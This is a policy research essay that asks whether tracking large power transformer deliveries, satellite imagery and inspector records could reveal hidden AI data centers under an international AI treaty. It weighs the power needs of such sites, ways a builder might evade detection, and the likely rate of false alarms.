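*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, five of which a country could use without the suspect's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Customs analysts would look for AI chips and other critical components, and satellites might show cooling units or "the movement of computing equipment." The paper does not discuss transformer deliveries.

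In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rely mainly on security features in chips, sensors attached to chips, and people with inside knowledge. They treat satellite images, news reports and suppliers' records as supplementary because a builder could get around them. Of these three, suppliers' records are the most relevant to transformers, since data centers use many specialized components besides chips.

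Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, pay more attention to power. They propose using satellites to spot power infrastructure being built, and checking the grid and off-grid generation for signs of large loads. But they recommend tracking AI chips instead of data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, and a treaty would restrict the chips themselves. A transformer is weaker evidence because it could just as well serve a steelworks or a town.

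*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a draft treaty that requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that these proposals use as a unit of measurement. The draft's definition of AI hardware includes "power supplies," which probably means equipment inside the data center rather than the substation outside.

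*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including all four of these. Its table lists eight categories of methods for finding hidden sites, from satellites to tracking where AI researchers work, and none covers heavy transport or deliveries of power equipment. The closest is monitoring power consumption, which works only once a site is running. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, suggests watching public data for building permits, electrical upgrades and grid-connection requests. Most of those records would appear before a transformer arrived.

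### How much power would a hidden site need?

A builder can avoid large power transformers by keeping each site small. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, and that 20,000 draw 32 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw 150 to 200 megawatts. The transformer counts in the table are rough estimates and include one spare where the site has its own high-voltage supply.

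| H100 chips at one site | Power | Transformers the site might use |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 kW | An ordinary commercial building's supply |
| 5,000 | About 6 MW | Small units that travel on ordinary trucks |
| 20,000 | 32 MW | Two of 50 MVA |
| 100,000 | 150–200 MW | Four of 84 MVA |

None of these sites needs a transformer of 100 MVA or more, and the 50 MVA units could travel on routine permits in Texas. But the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of draws 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone. A site that size would need at least 14 units of 84 MVA, including a spare, so its builder would have a strong reason to order larger ones.

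Builders can also split the work among sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centers. They argue that a government determined to break a treaty could afford this even if it cost 30 percent more than using one site. Each site would need only about 6 megawatts, so none would need a heavy transformer delivered.

The power needed for a given amount of computing is also falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. At that rate, a job that takes 200 megawatts today would take about 49 megawatts in three years. But a builder that wants to keep up with the largest AI developers may use all the power it can get.

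Satellites are already best at detecting sites big enough to need large transformers. Koopmanschap and Barten find that data centers above about 10 megawatts are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. In one test they report, image-recognition software found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Tracking transformer deliveries would therefore help most when a builder had hidden a large site's cooling equipment, perhaps underground, since the site would still need a large power supply.

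For smaller sites, electricity meters are more promising. Parshall calculates that even 16 chips running around the clock on their own meter would stand out from most businesses. Utilities have found hidden loads of about this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from power lines with those from customers' meters to find illegal cannabis farms, and cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent. But monitors would need the utility's cooperation, and Parshall's analysis leaves out sites that generate their own power.

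### Could a builder use transformers already in place?

If a site already has a strong grid connection, no transformer has to move. Wasil and colleagues mention putting a data center inside a power plant to disguise its energy use. Parshall considers hiding one behind a factory's meter and finds about fifty American industrial sites that average at least 150 megawatts. Each could mask a data center with 20,000 chips.

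This would defeat a search based only on deliveries, but few places would allow it. The fifty sites are all in well-documented industries, such as steelmaking and oil refining, and inspectors could visit every one. Parshall also assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden data center. A 200-megawatt data center would therefore need a host that averages at least 1,000 megawatts, more than almost any factory uses.

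A closed smelter or retired power plant has no such limit, because the data center could take over the whole grid connection. But new activity at a closed site would attract attention, and satellite images could show construction and cooling equipment.

### Transformers assembled on site

A builder that needs a full-size transformer can have it shipped in pieces, usually as three single-phase units. This triples the number of trips, and each unit can still weigh more than 100 tons. The builder could instead have the core and windings taken apart at the factory and reassembled at the substation, but manufacturers normally avoid this because of the moisture and testing problems described earlier.

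Japan is the main exception. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, says the country's strict weight and size limits make it impossible to ship many large transformers in one piece. Hitachi has supplied site-assembled transformers to substations since 1989. The first had a capacity of 250 MVA, and a later model handles 1,000 MVA at 500 kV.

Some designs divide the core, windings and tank into pieces that fit on ordinary low-bed trailers, which typically carry 35 to 55 tons (32 to 50 tonnes). Actual shipping weights for the pieces are hard to find, but ABB's proposed modules, at up to 46 tons (42 tonnes), are in the same range. The 335-ton, 500 MVA transformer in the Department of Energy's table might weigh about 250 tons in transit if shipped whole. Split into 46-ton pieces, it would need at least six loads, plus trucks for the oil and fittings. Each load would look like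 ordinary construction machinery, and many would need only a routine permit.

Other designs save much less weight. T&D World describes a transformer from Efacec's factory in Rincon, Georgia, that travels as three main units and a fourth piece that fits on top. A standard three-phase transformer of that size weighs more than 500 tons (454 tonnes). If the three main units shared that weight equally, each would weigh roughly 170 tons before draining. The design makes shipping possible, but the main units would still be superloads.

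Site assembly also adds work at the destination, where CIGRE says it requires a temporary building with a controlled environment. A satellite could photograph that building. *Innovative technology of site assembly transformer* (2026) reports a full-scale trial with a 250 MVA single-phase unit for 525 kV. The manufacturer designed all the main internal parts so they could be taken apart, built special transport tanks, and ran the full factory tests before disassembly and again after reassembly. Specialists would have to do much of this work on site, and any of them could report the project. Ordering a site-assembled transformer could also seem odd in a country where roads and railways can carry a normal one, because the buyer would be paying more for no obvious reason.

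### Waterways, private roads and vague paperwork

Moving a transformer by barge avoids most road permits and delays few drivers, but the site has to be near a harbor or landing that can take the weight. Few places are suitable, so monitors could watch them. Even the Three Mile Island transformer, which avoided Maryland's highways, had to pass through a port and finish its trip by road.

Teague and colleagues find a similar weakness in underwater data centers, which are hard to detect once they are running but easier to spot during construction. The builder needs a shipyard that can make large pressure vessels and a ship that can lay power cables. Only about 20 to 30 ships worldwide are suitable for laying the cables, and commercial ships like these normally broadcast their positions.

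Hauling a transformer on a private road requires no public permit, but the road must be built to carry the load, and the construction would show in satellite images. If the transformer comes from a distant factory or port, a private road also hides only the last part of the trip.

A builder can much more easily hide the buyer's name behind a freight agent or shell company. But the manufacturer has to know more than the import manifest shows, because it designs the transformer for particular voltages and often sends its own staff to help install it.

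A heavy move also involves many outsiders, like the eight crews on the first Ohio trip. Baker and colleagues point out that a builder who hires rare specialists, such as a company that builds underwater data centers, gives them a chance to expose the project. But heavy haulers deliver transformers to utilities all the time, so a driver might have no reason to suspect that the site was illegal. The driver could still tell an inspector where the load went.

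A government that controls its own records has the most ways to hide a delivery. It can classify the permit, tell the police to keep quiet and stop newspapers from reporting the convoy. China might hardly have to change its practice, since it is unclear whether individual permits there are public. But a cover story also has to match the records of the factory, the hauler and the grid operator. An imported transformer leaves records in another country too, though a country that makes its own transformers, as China does, can avoid this.

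### Could satellites see a move in progress?

The largest convoys are easily big enough. Transformer Technology's *Record-Size Transformer Begins Journey from Sweden to China* (2026) gives a length of 107 meters (351 feet) for a convoy that was almost certainly Mammoet's in Sweden. That convoy carried a 446-tonne (492-ton) transformer at around 5 kilometers an hour. The first Ohio transporter was much smaller, at 123 by 21 feet (37 by 6.4 meters).

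The table compares both vehicles with the size of a pixel in common types of satellite image.

| Type of image | Pixel size | Swedish convoy, length in pixels | Ohio transporter, length and width in pixels | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, free | 10 m | 11 | 4 by less than 1 | About every five days |
| Planet, commercial | About 3 m | 36 | 12 by 2 | About daily |
| Sharpest commercial | About 0.3 m | 357 | 125 by 21 | Mostly to order |

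In a Sentinel-2 image, the Ohio transporter would be a faint smudge at best. An image with 3-meter resolution could show a long, narrow object on a road, but a trailer carrying a wind turbine blade would look much the same. Only the sharpest images would show the rows of axles and the shape of the load. Satellites mostly take those images where a customer has requested them, so the observer has to know roughly where to look.

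Timing is a bigger problem than size. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, Planet has about 200 satellites that together can photograph much of the Earth every day. Suppose they take one picture of a road each morning and clouds hide the road in half of them. A move that lasts one day, like those in Ohio, would have a 50 percent chance of appearing in a clear picture. With a satellite that passes every five days, the chance would be 10 percent. The Arizona transformer was on the road for at least nine days, so it would almost certainly have appeared in a clear daily picture.

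The Swedish convoy traveled over two nights, so a satellite with an ordinary camera could have photographed it only while it was parked during the day. Radar satellites work at night and through clouds, but they show moving objects in the wrong place. Even at 5 kilometers an hour, a convoy could appear about 100 meters from its road.

Software could help search satellite images for these trailers. MizarVision, a Chinese company that owns no satellites, buys images and uses AI to label military aircraft and ships, according to Asia Times. Similar software could probably be trained to recognize a many-axle trailer. But trailers would be harder to find, because military aircraft gather at known bases and the United States has more than four million miles of public roads. The builder could also disguise the load. Scientific American reports that militaries are learning to fool commercial satellites,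 and a simple cover would hide a transformer's shape, though not the length of its trailer.

Satellites are better at finding the transformer after it arrives. The largest unit in the Department of Energy's table measures 56 feet by 40, or about six pixels by four in an image with 3-meter pixels. A transformer stays in place for decades, so a cloudy day hardly matters. Vantor (2026), which sells satellite images, says repeated pictures can show whether major equipment is present at a construction site. SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that heat from substations and cooling equipment can reveal when a data center starts running. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims. An underground site would be much harder to find this way than an ordinary one.

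### What could each observer learn?

How useful a move is to monitors depends heavily on who they are. A member of the public can combine a few open records with purchased images, while an inspector with treaty rights could ask the factory where every transformer went.

| Observer | Best sources | What they could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Notices, permits, photographs, commercial images | A load's size and rough destination, in an open country | Little access where the government controls records |
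| Foreign intelligence service | Better satellites, intercepted messages, human sources, allies' export records | Often the manufacturer and site, sometimes the buyer | A project that uses only domestic suppliers |
| Treaty inspector | Permits, factory records, site visits | Each transformer's buyer, capacity, voltages and location | Small units, old stock and existing connections |

**A member of the public** would have the most success finding sites that nobody is seriously hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located data centers holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI also uses land-use maps and gas-turbine permits.

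Paperwork can mislead monitors even when a project is public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares public claims with images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee. It finds inconsistencies between company announcements and visible activity, and concludes that permits and official timelines are not enough by themselves. Monitors would likewise need to check hauling permits against visible activity.

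**A foreign intelligence service** does not need the builder's cooperation. If a transformer came from an allied country, the service could ask that government for the manufacturer's records, which would name the buyer or at least the intermediary. It could also recruit someone at the hauler or the utility. Baker and colleagues caution that other countries may find evidence from spying hard to check, so the service might fail to persuade them even if it were sure of its findings.

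A treaty inspector could compare a factory's deliveries with the transformers standing in substations. Each unit has a serial number, so the inspector could tell if one were missing. Factories would also be fairly easy to watch, because transformers are so large that they can leave by only a few routes. Wasil and colleagues note that START I, a nuclear arms treaty, provided for continuous monitoring of specific facilities. The same method would suit a transformer factory.

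The inspector could check a random sample of deliveries instead of every unit. Suppose a country receives 1,000 large power transformers in a year and four of them go secretly to one data center. If the inspector picks 100 deliveries at random and looks for each transformer at its recorded address, the chance of picking at least one of the four is 34 percent. With 500 checks, the chance rises to 94 percent. This works only if the factory's list is complete and the builder did not stockpile transformers before the treaty began. The inspector could also miss a false description of the site on a quick visit, because the transformer would be at its recorded address.

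Inspection rights under a treaty might be weaker in practice. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, an Executive Council approves short-notice inspections of suspected sites. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and its proactive decisions need consensus. If that rule applies to these inspections, either country could block a visit to its own territory.

### What would false alarms cost?

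The error rates are largely unknown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. No such study seems to exist for transformer deliveries either, so any estimate depends on assumptions.

The earlier search for sets of identical transformers going to empty sites would flag roughly 134 deliveries a year, 96 of them for something other than a data center. Under a treaty, inspectors would already know about the declared data centers, so they would only have to investigate the 96, or 24 to 32 sites at three or four transformers each. By comparison, Parshall estimates that searching for small hidden groups of chips could require about 30,000 inspections a year in many scenarios, roughly as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out.

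Monitors could follow up every alarm, but the search would miss nearly half of the deliveries to data centers even if nobody was hiding, and a careful builder could easily avoid the pattern it looks for. Monitors could therefore conclude very little from the absence of an alarm.

The harm from a mistake also depends on the observer. A researcher might lose a few days, or draw unwanted attention to a substation that a city depends on. A wasted inspection does more harm if the site is secret for another reason. Scher and Thiergart point out that some data centers run classified government networks, which makes physical inspections politically difficult.

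A mistake by an intelligence service could be the most serious, because a false accusation might expose its sources and damage the treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft allows for "Protective Actions" and includes a dispute process to avoid unnecessary ones. A government considering a Protective Action would need far better evidence than a transformer delivery, such as proof that the site contains AI chips.
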